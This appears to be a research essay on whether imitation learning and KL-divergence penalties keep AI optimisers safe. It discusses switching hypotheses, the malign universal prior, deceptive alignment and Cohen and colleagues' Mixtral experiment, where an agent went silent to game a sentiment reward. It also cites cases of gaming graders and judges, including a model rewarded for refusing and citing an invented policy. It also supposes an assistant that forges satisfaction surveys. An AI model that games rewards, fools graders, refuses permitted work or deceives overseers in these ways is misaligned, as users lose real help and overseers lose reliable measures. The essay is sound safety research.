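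Krueger called this a very good argument, but was thinking of neural networks rather than Bayesian predictors. Krueger pictured a network learning through a series of sudden insights while memorising whatever they do not yet explain. It might discover planning in general before it learns the limits and quirks of human planning, and would be dangerous in between. Krueger had no experiments showing that networks learn in this order. If they do, further training on human data should correct the error, so the risk is greatest if engineers stop training too early.

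Cohen's reply rules out hypotheses in which the worker *always* plans superbly, but it leaves a gap even for a Bayesian imitator. A switching hypothesis, which predicts the worker's own behavior until the first fire report and superb planning afterwards, has so far fitted the record as well as the hypothesis that predicts human behavior throughout.

### Is competent planning simple?

The weight of that switching hypothesis depends on how many bits it takes to describe superb planning, which in one sense is very few. Cohen and colleagues describe the constant in their theorem as the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional instructions. A program made of these parts needs no built-in knowledge of routers or customers, because it can learn how the world works from the history and then search through every possible course of action.

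It would also never finish on a real computer. A planner that finishes in time needs shortcuts and prior knowledge, which make its program longer. A switching hypothesis can reuse some of these from the program that predicts the worker, since predicting someone who plans requires some model of planning. But that model plans like a support worker, so without Krueger's limit it would look further ahead using the same rules of thumb and mistaken beliefs about routers.

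Human-level planning towards a strange goal takes few extra bits to describe, and so does perfect planning that no computer can carry out. The case that matters for real systems is superhuman planning that a computer can carry out, and nobody knows how many extra bits that takes to describe.

### Agents inside the hypotheses

In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a stranger possibility, that agents inside a simulated universe could manipulate a predictor's output. The universal prior includes every program, and some short programs simulate whole universes. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows simple rules but can produce rich patterns. Agents with preferences would probably evolve in some of these universes. They might work out that someone elsewhere uses programs like theirs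 to make predictions, and arrange part of their universe to match the data that person is trying to predict. The program that simulates them would then gain posterior weight. At a well-chosen moment, they could make it predict something false to influence whoever relies on it.

For the router company, this would be an elaborate switching hypothesis. It would predict the worker's replies perfectly for years and then predict a reply that served the simulated agents. Its program would not need to contain a test for the event or a description of the new behaviour, because the agents would choose the event and the behaviour themselves.

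Christiano argues that such a roundabout program could outweigh an honest one, because an honest program has to specify where in the universe the data come from, which takes many bits. Suppose a universe contains 2^100 places from which someone could read data, and people base important decisions on 2^20 of them. Picking one place out of all 2^100 takes 100 bits, while picking one out of the 2^20 takes only 20. Agents who want influence would concentrate on those 2^20 places, so their program could save 80 bits. It would outweigh the honest program if the agents themselves take fewer than 80 bits to specify.

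Christiano told a fuller version of the story in the comments on Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021), in which a civilisation spends a billion billion years studying how others use such predictors. It doesn't know which part of its universe the program copies to the output, so it writes its message in many places, such as high-energy particles, huge structures and vast numbers of cameras.

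Cohen objected that the agents can never observe the output, so no amount of intelligence would help them guess which part of their universe counts. Christiano answered that a particular camera on Earth is an equally arbitrary place to read data from. A civilisation that is trying to send a signal can cover far more of the possible places than one camera does. This seems a fair answer to the claim that control is impossible, but the agents' guesswork still adds bits to their hypothesis. Cohen later estimated how many:

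| What has to happen | Cohen's estimate in bits |
|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 |
| The program has not yet started its output | 18 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 |
| They decide to imitate important data sources | 15 |
| They decide to make a false prediction later | 5 |
| **Total** | **96** |

For comparison, Cohen allowed 30 bits for a program that goes directly to the short list of important data sources, with no agents involved. Both programs then need the same number of bits to pick the right source from the list, so those bits cancel. On these figures, the deceptive program is 66 bits longer and has about 10^-20 times the direct program's weight.

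Cohen's ranges were wide, 18 to 150 bits for the agents' guess and 18 to 100 for the direct program. Cohen also lowered the 40 bits to 25 during the discussion. Christiano thought there would always be a simpler variant of the direct program, which searches for some pattern that a civilisation could build on purpose. The last two rows of the table imply that only one civilisation in a million would try to interfere, and Christiano found that fraction surprisingly low, though not indefensible. Nobody has written any of these programs, so a difference of a few dozen bits would be hard to settle.

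Another problem, as *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out, is that no program can compute the universal prior, so agents inside a program can't, strictly speaking, use it or simulate anyone else who does. They could still simulate someone who uses an approximation, which is all that real engineers could use. But a practical approximation might be unable to run a program that simulates a universe for billions of years. The argument is therefore more convincing for an ideal imitator than for one that engineers could build.

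### How much do the deceptive hypotheses weigh?

Christiano and Cohen argued about the total weight of deceptive hypotheses in February 2021, when Cohen announced *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The imitator in that paper asks the human for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. Christiano asked about the ratio of the deceptive hypotheses' total weight to the correct hypothesis's weight, which affects how often the imitator may have to ask.

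Cohen's best guess was that the correct hypothesis is shorter than a deceptive one. A deceptive hypothesis has to compute both what the human would do and when to deceive, so removing the second computation should leave a shorter program that is correct.

Christiano replied that a part of a program can be longer than the whole. A short program can generate a huge table of the worker's replies and then look each reply up. The table is part of the calculation, but as a separate program it would be much longer than the one that generates it. In the same way, agents inside a short program might work out a long and accurate model of the worker. Cohen would have to show that an honest program could always use the same reasoning without the agents. Christiano said that if this were true, no special safeguard would be needed, because the simplest model would already be safe. Cohen agreed and said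 that this was the most likely case.

Christiano was much less confident. If the best models of the worker take a trillion bits, it would not be surprising if the honest one needed 100 more bits than a deceptive one. That difference is one part in ten billion, but would give the deceptive model 2^100 times the weight of the honest one. In a later comment, Christiano put significant probability on this ratio being at least 2^100, and believed that Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, did too.

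If Cohen is right, ordinary Bayesian prediction is fairly safe. But if the ratio is 2^100, the imitator would give almost all its weight to the deceptive hypotheses when they make their false prediction.

Vanessa Kosoy, also an alignment researcher, suggested changing the prior. Kosoy agreed that simulated agents might gain their advantage from the *bridge rules*, the part of a hypothesis that turns a simulated world into predicted data. Kosoy's prior gives these rules a large allowance:

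1. Draw a program from the universal prior, to supply the physics.
2. Draw a number from a distribution that often produces large numbers.
3. Build a simple machine with that many internal states and random rules for moving between them.
4. Feed the program's output through the machine to get the predicted data.

Since every hypothesis gets this allowance, agents should gain little by making the bridge rules shorter.

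Christiano suggested that a giant universe might get around this by carrying out every possible computation, so that the machine could pick out whichever one the hypothesis needed. Kosoy answered that the machine would be very unlikely to pick out the right one. The chance that a random machine with m states picks out a particular k-bit program is roughly m^-k, compared with 2^-k for drawing the program directly. For a 100-bit program and a machine with 1,000 states, these chances are about 10^-300 and 10^-30.

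Christiano still found the approach frightening, because any prior that people write down may have other flaws, and agents inside a hypothesis could exploit one that the prior's designers had missed. Kosoy was more optimistic, arguing that a prior that favours a certain kind of universe also favours agents who evolved in that kind of universe. Those agents would tend to share the prior's bias and aim at universes that fit it, which would make them worse at imitating ours. Kosoy thought some version of the proposal could become a theorem, but did not prove one in the thread.

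### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction. The paper appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, four months after the published version of Theorem 1, which they also co-authored.

They argue that an imitator that took control and then let everyone die would be easy to tell apart from a human, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Such an imitator would not be successful, since a successful imitator is by definition hard to tell apart from a human.

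This is a good reason to expect safe behaviour in familiar situations. However, no human has been in a position to take total control, so the record has no direct evidence of what people would do with the opportunity. It does have plenty of indirect evidence, since people write constantly about what they value. An imitator would have to generalise from that evidence, and hypotheses that fit the record equally well would make different predictions.

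Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion. In reply to Krueger, they ask why an imitator clever enough to take over the world could not tell human plans from optimal ones. Even very thorough human work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of the result.

Cohen and Hutter then consider a harder case. In some contexts, every recorded action might be optimal, so the data would fit an optimal planner as well as a human. They reply that a predictor has to explain the whole dataset, and that a model in which people act like people in most contexts but like optimal planners in a few special ones would be "curiously cumbersome". Engineers also couldn't easily create the problem by recording only optimal actions, because people generally can't tell which actions are optimal.

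They answer Christiano with the comparison Cohen made in 2021. A program could choose directly from the same data sources that the simulated agents would choose to imitate, without simulating any agents. They add that if the version with agents were simpler, we should also conclude that something like Descartes' demon has been feeding us our own experiences.

Christiano had already answered a related point from Kosoy in the 2021 thread. The simplest program that predicts well may have to reason about which parts of the world matter, but this doesn't mean reality works that way. We can therefore reject the demon and still think the universal prior gives such hypotheses too much weight. An imitator with that prior would have the problem even if its designers didn't share its beliefs. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks the argument is only possibly correct for the AI systems people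 will actually build.

In another of the six arguments, Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that anything able to simulate a human doing means-end reasoning must contain the ability to do means-end reasoning. Cohen and Hutter accept that the imitator may contain this ability, but a planning routine needs to be given a goal and a list of available actions. If the imitator simulates someone planning to manufacture computers by sending emails, the routine outputs a plan for that person, but no emails are sent unless another part of the system sends them.

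Evan Hubinger and colleagues described *deceptive alignment* in 2019. In the version that Cohen and Hutter discuss, a neural network contains an agent that knows it is in training. It imitates humans well so that training will leave it unchanged, then pursues its own goal once people start using the network. Cohen and Hutter argue that nothing in the training data would lead the agent to see its situation this way. They also point out that during training, the agent's only useful job is to approve the output of the part that predicts humans. A component that always approves would do this equally well, so training should gradually remove the agent. They do not consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

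Training would not reduce the weight a Bayesian imitator gives to the agent. The agent is part of a switching hypothesis, which predicts human actions until training ends and the agent's actions afterward, so the training data can't count against it.

### Small enough to sample, large enough to exploit

The cumbersome model is a switching hypothesis like the one in the proof of Theorem 1, and the theorem's Δ bits measure how cumbersome it is. Cohen and Hutter are right that an imitator should strongly prefer a model without the exception, but with a preference of Δ bits, the model with the exception still has a weight of 2^-Δ relative to the simpler one.

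Whether this weight matters depends on how people use the imitator. Suppose the assistant samples every reply from its mixture and keeps updating on its own replies. Over the whole history, its behaviour then has the same probabilities as if someone had drawn one hypothesis at the start, using the posterior weights as the odds, and followed it ever after. If all the dangerous hypotheses together have a weight of one in a million, the chance that the assistant ever follows one is one in a million, however many chats it handles. (If it restarts with every chat, it makes a new draw each time.)

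An optimiser doesn't have to wait for a lucky draw, because it can seek the behaviour out. The table shows the difference, supposing that the only hypotheses left are a human one and some that depart from it at the same event, all in the same way:

| Weight of the departing hypotheses relative to the human one | Chance that a sampled imitator departs | Optimiser's penalty for departing (nats) |
|---|---|---|
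| 2^-150 | 7 × 10^-46 | 104 |
| 2^-66 | 1.4 × 10^-20 | 45.7 |
| 2^-20 | 1 in a million | 13.9 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.7 |
| 2^100 | Almost certain | Almost 0 |

If superb planning after a fire report takes 150 extra bits (104 nats), a sampled imitator will never show it in practice. A hard KL budget of 20 nats would also exclude it, unless other hypotheses made the behaviour more probable. But with the penalty coefficient of 0.05 used earlier, 104 nats subtract 5.2 points of survey score. An optimiser that gains 0.3 points per chat would recover that in 18 chats, provided the history does not restart. So an imitator that is safe to sample from could still fail to restrain an optimiser.

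Cohen and Hutter similarly regard long-term planning agents trained by reinforcement learning as a serious danger, and want regulators to treat imitators differently. Theorem 1 doesn't prove that sampling is safe, however, because it only puts a lower limit on the weight of the switching hypotheses. Sampling is safe only if the *total* weight of all the dangerous hypotheses is small. It would be small if the true policy had nearly all the posterior weight, but the imitator may never learn enough about a demonstrator as complicated as a person for that to happen.

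The row for 2^-66 uses the difference between Cohen's two estimates, taking the direct program as the human hypothesis. The last row is the ratio that Christiano feared. Their disagreement therefore matters most for an imitator that people only sample from. Such an imitator would be extremely safe on the first figure and hopeless on the second. For an optimiser, deceptive hypotheses are useful only if the false prediction happens to raise its score. A hypothesis that switches directly to pursuing the score is more useful to it and needs no simulated civilisation.

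Hubinger doubts that either figure captures the main danger. In the 2021 thread, he first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by making the imitator Bayesian, but withdrew the objection after the researcher Rohin Shah explained that the Bayesian updating stood for the training process. He still thought most of the danger lay in the ways real training departs from Bayesian updating.

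## What happened when an optimiser was set against a language model's small probabilities?

The argument so far is about an ideal imitator that no computer can run. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on the base version of Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. By their account, it was nearly state of the art at the time. They trained an agent to earn high rewards in conversations while keeping its total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats, and the agent learned to say nothing.

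### A teacher and a student

The agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral plays the student. After each of the student's replies, a small language model called DistilBERT rates how positive the reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives this rating as its reward. The episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens. The reward is a plausible but imperfect measure of good teaching, much like the survey score in the router example.

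Mixtral is also the base policy, so the agent's budget limits how far the teacher's lines can depart from what Mixtral would have written for the teacher. The student's lines don't count towards the budget.

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual method, a fixed KL penalty per token, but had trouble tuning it. Once the agent found a sufficiently profitable strategy, the reward swamped the penalty. If they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never got started. They therefore built the limit into the agent itself. Before each token, the agent's network does two things:

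- It adjusts Mixtral's probabilities for the 32,000 possible tokens.
- It chooses what fraction of its remaining budget to use on this token (1/16 at the start of training).

The software then blends the adjusted probabilities with Mixtral's own, in the proportion that uses that much of the budget. After the agent picks a token, the software divides the agent's probability for that token by Mixtral's and deducts the natural logarithm of the result from the budget. For example, if the agent gave the token a probability of 0.5 and Mixtral gave it 0.01, the deduction is ln 50, or about 3.9 nats.

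They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, raising the budget gradually from zero over the first half of training. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it was reasonable in a test of what strong optimisers do, but its low reward shows that training did not always find the high-reward behaviour.

### Why silence paid

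An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, while a cheerful reply could earn nearly 1. Silence can still earn more in total, because the agent maximises its reward over the whole episode and empty replies use very few tokens. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 50 tokens and earns 0.9, while a blank one takes 8 tokens, just enough for the speakers' names and some line breaks. An episode then has room for about 5 ordinary exchanges, which earn 4.5 in total, or 32 blank ones, which earn 16. Silence would have been a bad choice if the reward had been the average rating per reply.

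The 20-nat agents went almost completely silent in this way. In the transcript that Cohen and colleagues print, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for even more replies. A 10-nat agent's budget was too small for that switch. The agent also could not ensure that every reply was empty, but it used nearly all of its budget trying, with moderate success.

The optimiser used much of its divergence budget on the first few replies. After several blank lines, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more of them, so staying silent added little divergence, as with the switching hypotheses in Theorem 1.

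The software also made silence easier by sampling the student's replies at a temperature of 0.05, which makes a model almost always choose its most probable next token. Once a blank had become the most probable reply, the student would reliably give one, whereas a human student would probably have asked what was wrong. The student's blank replies used none of the agent's budget.

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halves the average divergence per token. The 10-nat agents left about the same share of replies empty as before, and the 20-nat agents left a larger share empty, even though the lower average might be expected to make both behave more like Mixtral. A 20-nat agent in a long episode has the same average divergence as a 10-nat agent in a short one (0.039 nats per token), but it leaves a much larger share of its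 replies empty.

To measure the damage, they asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts:

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and 20-nat agents | Mixtral, 88.7% to 11.3% | Mixtral, 96.0% to 4.0% |
| Mixtral and 10-nat agents | Mixtral, 84.7% to 15.3% | Mixtral, 71.0% to 29.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82.3% to 17.7% | 10-nat, 85.7% to 14.3% |

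The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points, about what 300 pairs per comparison would give. They account for the limited number of transcripts, but not for how much the results might vary if more agents were trained. These figures come from the preprint. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Cohen and colleagues still present the experiment as evidence that the theory is plausibly relevant in practice, but they give no figures there.

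GPT-3.5 is a weak judge by current standards, and even stronger ones can be fooled. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a small model that learned to refuse requests, cite a usage policy it had made up, and declare the refusal appropriate. In a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, this model beat a much stronger one about 90% of the time. But it had been rewarded in training for scoring well with a language model judge, whereas the teacher agents never trained against GPT-3.5. Even a mediocre judge can prefer a teacher who talks to one who doesn't, so the direction of GPT-3.5's preference is more certain than the exact percentages.

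### Would real teachers be silent this often?

The experiment shows that a KL budget can fail to prevent bad behaviour. The theory also requires Mixtral to give silence more probability than the people it imitates would, and Cohen and colleagues argue that it does. If the agent is always silent and its divergence from Mixtral is at most 10 nats, then Mixtral must give silence a probability of at least e^-10, or about 1 in 22,000. They find it implausible that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. So they guess that the agent is more than 10 nats from the real source of the data, although it is within 10 nats of Mixtral.

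The calculation depends on the agent *always* being silent. If it is silent in only some episodes, the same budget allows Mixtral's probability to be much lower:

| Share of episodes in which a 10-nat agent shows a behaviour | Mixtral's probability for it must be at least |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 22,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 96,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 1.9 billion |

The 10-nat agents were only moderately successful at producing silence. The argument works only if some pattern, such as a minimum share of blank replies, appears in nearly all of their episodes but in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations with real teachers. Such a pattern may well exist, but it would be milder than total silence, and real teachers might show it more often.

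The 20-nat agents behaved this way much more consistently, but the inference is weaker for them. A budget of 20 nats only requires Mixtral's probability to be at least 1 in 485 million, and real transcripts plausibly contain a silent teacher more often than that.

Mixtral learned from text on the web rather than from a collection of recorded lessons, so the demonstrator is whatever produced that text. The text may include worksheets with lines for pupils to fill in, script templates, and transcripts that lost some of their words when a program copied them. If one in a thousand transcripts in this format contained a run of blank turns, Mixtral would be correct to assign such runs about that probability. The agent would then be within about 7 nats of the true source of the data, so even a penalty based on the real demonstrator would not have stopped it.

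This doesn't settle the matter, because a worksheet is usually blank from the beginning, whereas the agent's transcripts start with ordinary conversation. The relevant case is a teacher going silent after a few natural exchanges, which must be rarer. But any document can break off in the middle. In the published transcripts, the agent's episodes can continue past the end-of-text token with unusual characters, so Mixtral may partly have been predicting that the conversation was over.

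Anyone with a copy of Mixtral can calculate the probability it gives to a particular run of blank replies by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. It is harder to count how often such a run appears in real text, because Mistral has not released the training data. It would be better to repeat the experiment on a model with public training data, so that someone could compare the model's probability with the actual frequency.

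### How closely does this match the theorem?

Cohen and colleagues concede that the experiment does not support one step of their argument, that policies earning nearly the highest reward have short descriptions. Silence probably does earn close to the maximum reward, but that isn't why it is simple. A program can produce silence without searching for good replies or representing sentiment. In another environment, the most profitable behaviour might need a long description, and the experiment doesn't show whether a 20-nat budget would then be enough.

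The experiment is better evidence that an optimiser can exploit small probabilities, since the agents often produced a behaviour that Mixtral would rarely have produced. Nobody has measured whether Mixtral is more likely to be silent than real teachers are. The experiment also doesn't show that simple behaviours incur a smaller penalty than complex ones, because it found a small penalty for one simple behaviour but had no complex behaviour to compare it with. A useful control would be to reward the agent for some arbitrary long text and see whether it could produce that text despite the penalty.

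The theorem also requires an unprecedented event. In the experiment, the conversation starts normally and nothing new happens until the agent itself goes silent. Mixtral may give blank replies some probability because it is uncertain about an unfamiliar situation, because blank replies are in its data, or because its training was imperfect, and the result would look the same in each case.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain a 2023 finding by Leo Gao and others. When an optimiser pursues an imperfect reward, the true reward tends to rise at first and then fall as the optimiser's KL divergence from the base policy grows. We should expect this fall if simple, unwanted behaviours score well on the imperfect reward and require only a moderate KL divergence.

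Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe another way the KL penalty can fail. If the errors in a reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous errors are not vanishingly rare, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while diverging only slightly from the base policy and being no more useful than it. The reward models they tested appeared to have lighter tails. Heavy tails can't explain what happened to the teacher, because no reply could earn more than 1 and the number of replies was limited. Both failures allow a bad policy to stay close to the base policy, but only the one Cohen and colleagues describe depends on the base policy being an imitation.

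### Similar experiments since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a replication with a newer model. Several later experiments bear on parts of the result.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The models quickly settled on the format of a single dataset. Before reinforcement learning, one model wrote 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in another. Within one pass through the training problems, it mostly used the second. Raising the KL penalty tenfold preserved some of the other formats, but the model still used the same one most often.

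This confirms that reinforcement learning can make one of a model's existing behaviours dominant, though these behaviours were already common and all came from the training data. The format that became dominant was not always the simplest. Models with 150 million parameters mostly ended up producing short, code-like solutions, while models with a billion parameters trained on the same mixture tended to use ordinary language. A larger model can answer more questions correctly in ordinary language, so the simpler format may have lost its advantage.

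Rarer behaviours are harder for an optimiser to find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a second model judging its answers. The judge sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before this training, the model gave such answers 19 times in 174,760 attempts, or about once in 9,200. By the ln(1/p) formula, making them certain would take about 9.1 nats per answer, which is less than the smaller of the teacher's budgets. Training included no KL penalty to discourage them. Yet in control runs that started from such low rates, the model never learned to exploit the judge within 300 training steps.

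Exploitation occurred only after Lyu and colleagues added the worthless answers to the model's earlier training examples. They could then predict which trick the model would exploit first by multiplying how often it produced each one by how often the judge accepted it. The trick with the highest product came first in all 12 main runs in which exploitation occurred. A trick the judge nearly always accepted could be exploited later than one the model tried more often.

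An optimiser that learns only from what it happens to try may never discover a behaviour with a credence of one in a million, even if that behaviour would fit within the KL budget, so such a small credence may be harmless in practice. The teacher agents trained for six million steps, or at least 23,000 episodes at one token per step. If Mixtral produced a wholly silent episode once in 22,000 attempts, they would have seen very few by chance. But they had an easier route, because they could learn silence one reply at a time. A single blank reply probably raises the total reward a little by saving tokens. An optimiser that plans ahead might not need to learn so gradually.

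Later work has also found a fixed penalty difficult to tune. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without any such penalty exploited a faulty grader in up to 49.8% of cases. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the exploitation, but mostly by preventing useful learning as well, and the model's accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of its starting value. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model have less effect, because the reward tends to be more accurate there. It reports better results than with a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out by default because it had not improved their results.

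Models have also learned to leave things blank or do nothing in other settings. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a model that was supposed to write down its observations before answering, but sometimes left that part empty and still earned the reward. When the researchers added a reward for length, some of its outputs contained extra empty sections. In *RLVP* (2026), agents that were penalised for breaking rules but not rewarded for finishing the task stopped completing tasks in every run, since doing nothing was enough to avoid the penalties. These cases suggest that reinforcement learning easily arrives at blank output or inaction when the reward allows it, whether or not the base policy resembles a Bayesian imitator.

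## Do trained neural networks keep the uncertainty an ideal Bayesian would?

In the Mixtral experiment, an optimiser exploited the probability that a real language model gave to silence, but the experiment couldn't show where that probability came from. In the theory, it comes from a posterior over many hypotheses that have fitted the data so far. A neural network, however, has only one set of *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside it. *Gradient descent* sets them by repeatedly making small changes that reduce the prediction error.

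Cohen and colleagues connect neural networks to the ideal Bayesian by citing Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has argued that neural networks generalise well because they roughly share the universal prior's preference for short programs. Cohen and colleagues' argument applies to a network only if it keeps some credence on actions the demonstrator never takes and that credence favours simple actions.

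### Probability on garbled text

The last step of a language model's calculation gives every token some probability. The network computes a score z for each token, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j).

A softmax gives every token a positive probability, although a token whose score is 20 below the highest gets at most 1 in 485 million. Even a network with random weights gives every token a positive probability, so this is not a sign of Bayesian caution. A more informative test is whether a model gives unlikely text more probability than the demonstrator does.

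Nobody can check this exactly for human text, because nobody knows the true probabilities. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided the problem by using a language model as the demonstrator. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2, an early OpenAI model design, on 1.5 million sentences from the web, then treated its output as a language in which they could calculate the probability of any sentence. They trained new models on a million sentences sampled from this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

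The new models gave the test sentences too little probability, especially the rarer ones. After about five passes through the training data, one model estimated the probabilities of its training sentences almost perfectly but still underestimated those of the test sentences.

A model's probabilities add up to one, so the missing probability had to be somewhere else, and it had not gone to the most common sentences. To find it, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. Across 15 million edited sentences, the model underestimated the probability of those with few edits and overestimated the probability of those with many. It also overestimated the probability of random strings of tokens.

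This is good evidence that an imitator can give too much probability to things its demonstrator would hardly ever produce, but weaker evidence for the Bayesian explanation. When LeBrun and colleagues increased the training data to 30 million sentences, the errors shrank at first and then levelled off. The test sentences came from the same source as the training sentences, so an ideal Bayesian with the true language among its hypotheses would have kept improving. The remaining error probably comes from the limits of the network or its training.

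The models did worse when the language was more predictable. That is a bad sign for a support assistant that learns by imitating a worker, because a worker who mostly sends standard replies is very predictable.

Random edits usually produce text with a long description, so we can't tell from the experiment whether simple behaviours get extra probability. LeBrun and colleagues cite two earlier findings that are more relevant. Stahlberg and Byrne found in 2019 that translation models put significant probability on an empty translation, and Welleck and others found in 2020 that language models give high probability to repetitive text. Empty and repetitive texts both have some of the shortest descriptions. But an empty translation also has an advantage unrelated to short programs, because its probability is that of a single end marker, while the probability of a full translation is a product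 of many numbers below one.

All these models are small by current standards. More recent work on rare outputs instead measures how often a given token is the model's *top* choice on randomly drawn inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared several ways of estimating this frequency on eight kinds of input, including English and Spanish text. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied tokens that are the top choice for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion.

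Drawing billions of inputs would take too long, so Parulekar and Liu break each rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a billion, for example, can be split into nine steps that each have a probability of 1/10. They tested the method on networks of one, two and four layers. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the strongest earlier method on two of the three networks and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the earlier method could do better, because it tends to overestimate.

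For the router company, this would be the share of customer messages after which the assistant's most likely reply is to forge the survey. This share is separate from the credence in forgery after one particular message, but it also matters if an optimiser can influence what customers write. The optimiser could steer a chat towards one of the rare messages after which forgery is the most likely reply and the penalty would be small.

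### How one set of weights can average many hypotheses

A single network can behave like a mixture of many hypotheses. Suppose we repeatedly pick a coin at random, with every bias equally likely, toss it many times, and train a network to predict each toss from the earlier ones. The Bayesian mixture over all the coins has the lowest possible average error. If the first three tosses are heads, this mixture gives another head a probability of 4/5, by Laplace's rule. A network that reaches the lowest error must therefore also give 4/5, even though its weights contain no list of coins.

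Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review the evidence for the view that a trained network is an *amortised* Bayesian predictor. Training does the computationally heavy averaging in advance, and the finished network produces the result in one pass. The network matches the ideal Bayesian predictor exactly only if it can represent the mixture and training finds the best weights.

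In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) compared trained neural networks with context-tree weighting on sequences of zeros and ones in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. Context-tree weighting is the exact Bayesian predictor for such sequences. They trained each network for 500,000 steps, with 128 sequences of 256 symbols per step. On 6,000 new sequences of the same length, the largest Transformer (the design behind current language models) matched the Bayesian predictor. The largest LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory, also matched it.

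On sequences of 1,024 symbols, however, the Transformers failed, while the LSTMs did best. Going past 256 symbols is an unprecedented event with a very short description, but the rules behind the sequences don't change at that point, so the exact Bayesian predictor still works. The Transformers lost accuracy in general, rather than just giving a small credence to some simple alternative, so they misplaced more probability than the ideal Bayesian did.

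Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on the output of random programs in a language with seven instructions. No one can compute the ideal universal predictor, so they used the programs that had produced the sequences to calculate an upper limit on its error. All the networks had errors below this limit, but the limit is loose. The networks made larger errors on the output of longer programs, as a universal predictor would. However, short programs are common in data of this kind, so the networks could have learned to favor them from the data. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal predictors.

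Large language models fail at least one test of Bayesian behaviour. If the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, after three heads, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 4/5 that the next toss is heads. Another head would raise this to 5/6, and a tail would lower it to 4/6. The weighted average is 4/5 × 5/6 + 1/5 × 4/6 = 4/5. Genewein and colleagues report that Falck and others tested leading language models for this property and found systematic violations. Genewein's group thinks the violations show how far real models are from the ideal, but don't refute the theory of what perfect training would produce.

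### Situations that training rarely reaches

The averaging argument covers uncertainty about which coin from the training data produced the current input. But Cohen and colleagues' theorem is about events that have never happened, and training gives much weaker guarantees about those.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* shows how badly a nearly perfect network can behave after a rare history. Its proof takes a good predictor of zeros and ones, picks a history to which the ideal mixture gives probability q, and replaces the next N predictions with coin tosses. This adds at most qN bits to the predictor's error, averaged over all demonstrators in proportion to their prior weights. If q is one in a million, 10,000 useless predictions in a row add at most 0.01 bits to this average. The added error can be far larger for a demonstrator with a small prior weight.

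We can apply the same reasoning to the router company. Suppose the ideal mixture gives forgery a credence of 1 in 1,000 after a fire report, and one chat history in a million contains such a report. The table shows how much a network's average error would rise if it gave forgery some other credence:

| Network's credence in forgery after a fire report | Rise in average error (nats per history) | Optimiser's penalty for forgery (nats) |
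|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 7 × 10^-7 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 (the ideal) | 0 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 6 × 10^-9 | 13.8 |
| 10^-30 | 6 × 10^-8 | 69.1 |

No realistic training run would detect differences this small, yet they determine whether an optimiser can forge surveys on a budget of 20 nats. If the training data contain no fire reports, the measured error is the same in every row. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* also points out that a predictor trained on a finite sample may give zero probability to an event missing from that sample. A softmax would avoid an exact zero, but it could still give the event a probability as low as the one in the last row.

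After an unprecedented event, the ideal Bayesian's credence has a lower limit. A network's credence could be much higher or much lower than that limit, depending on how the network generalises from the situations it has seen.

### Simplicity bias

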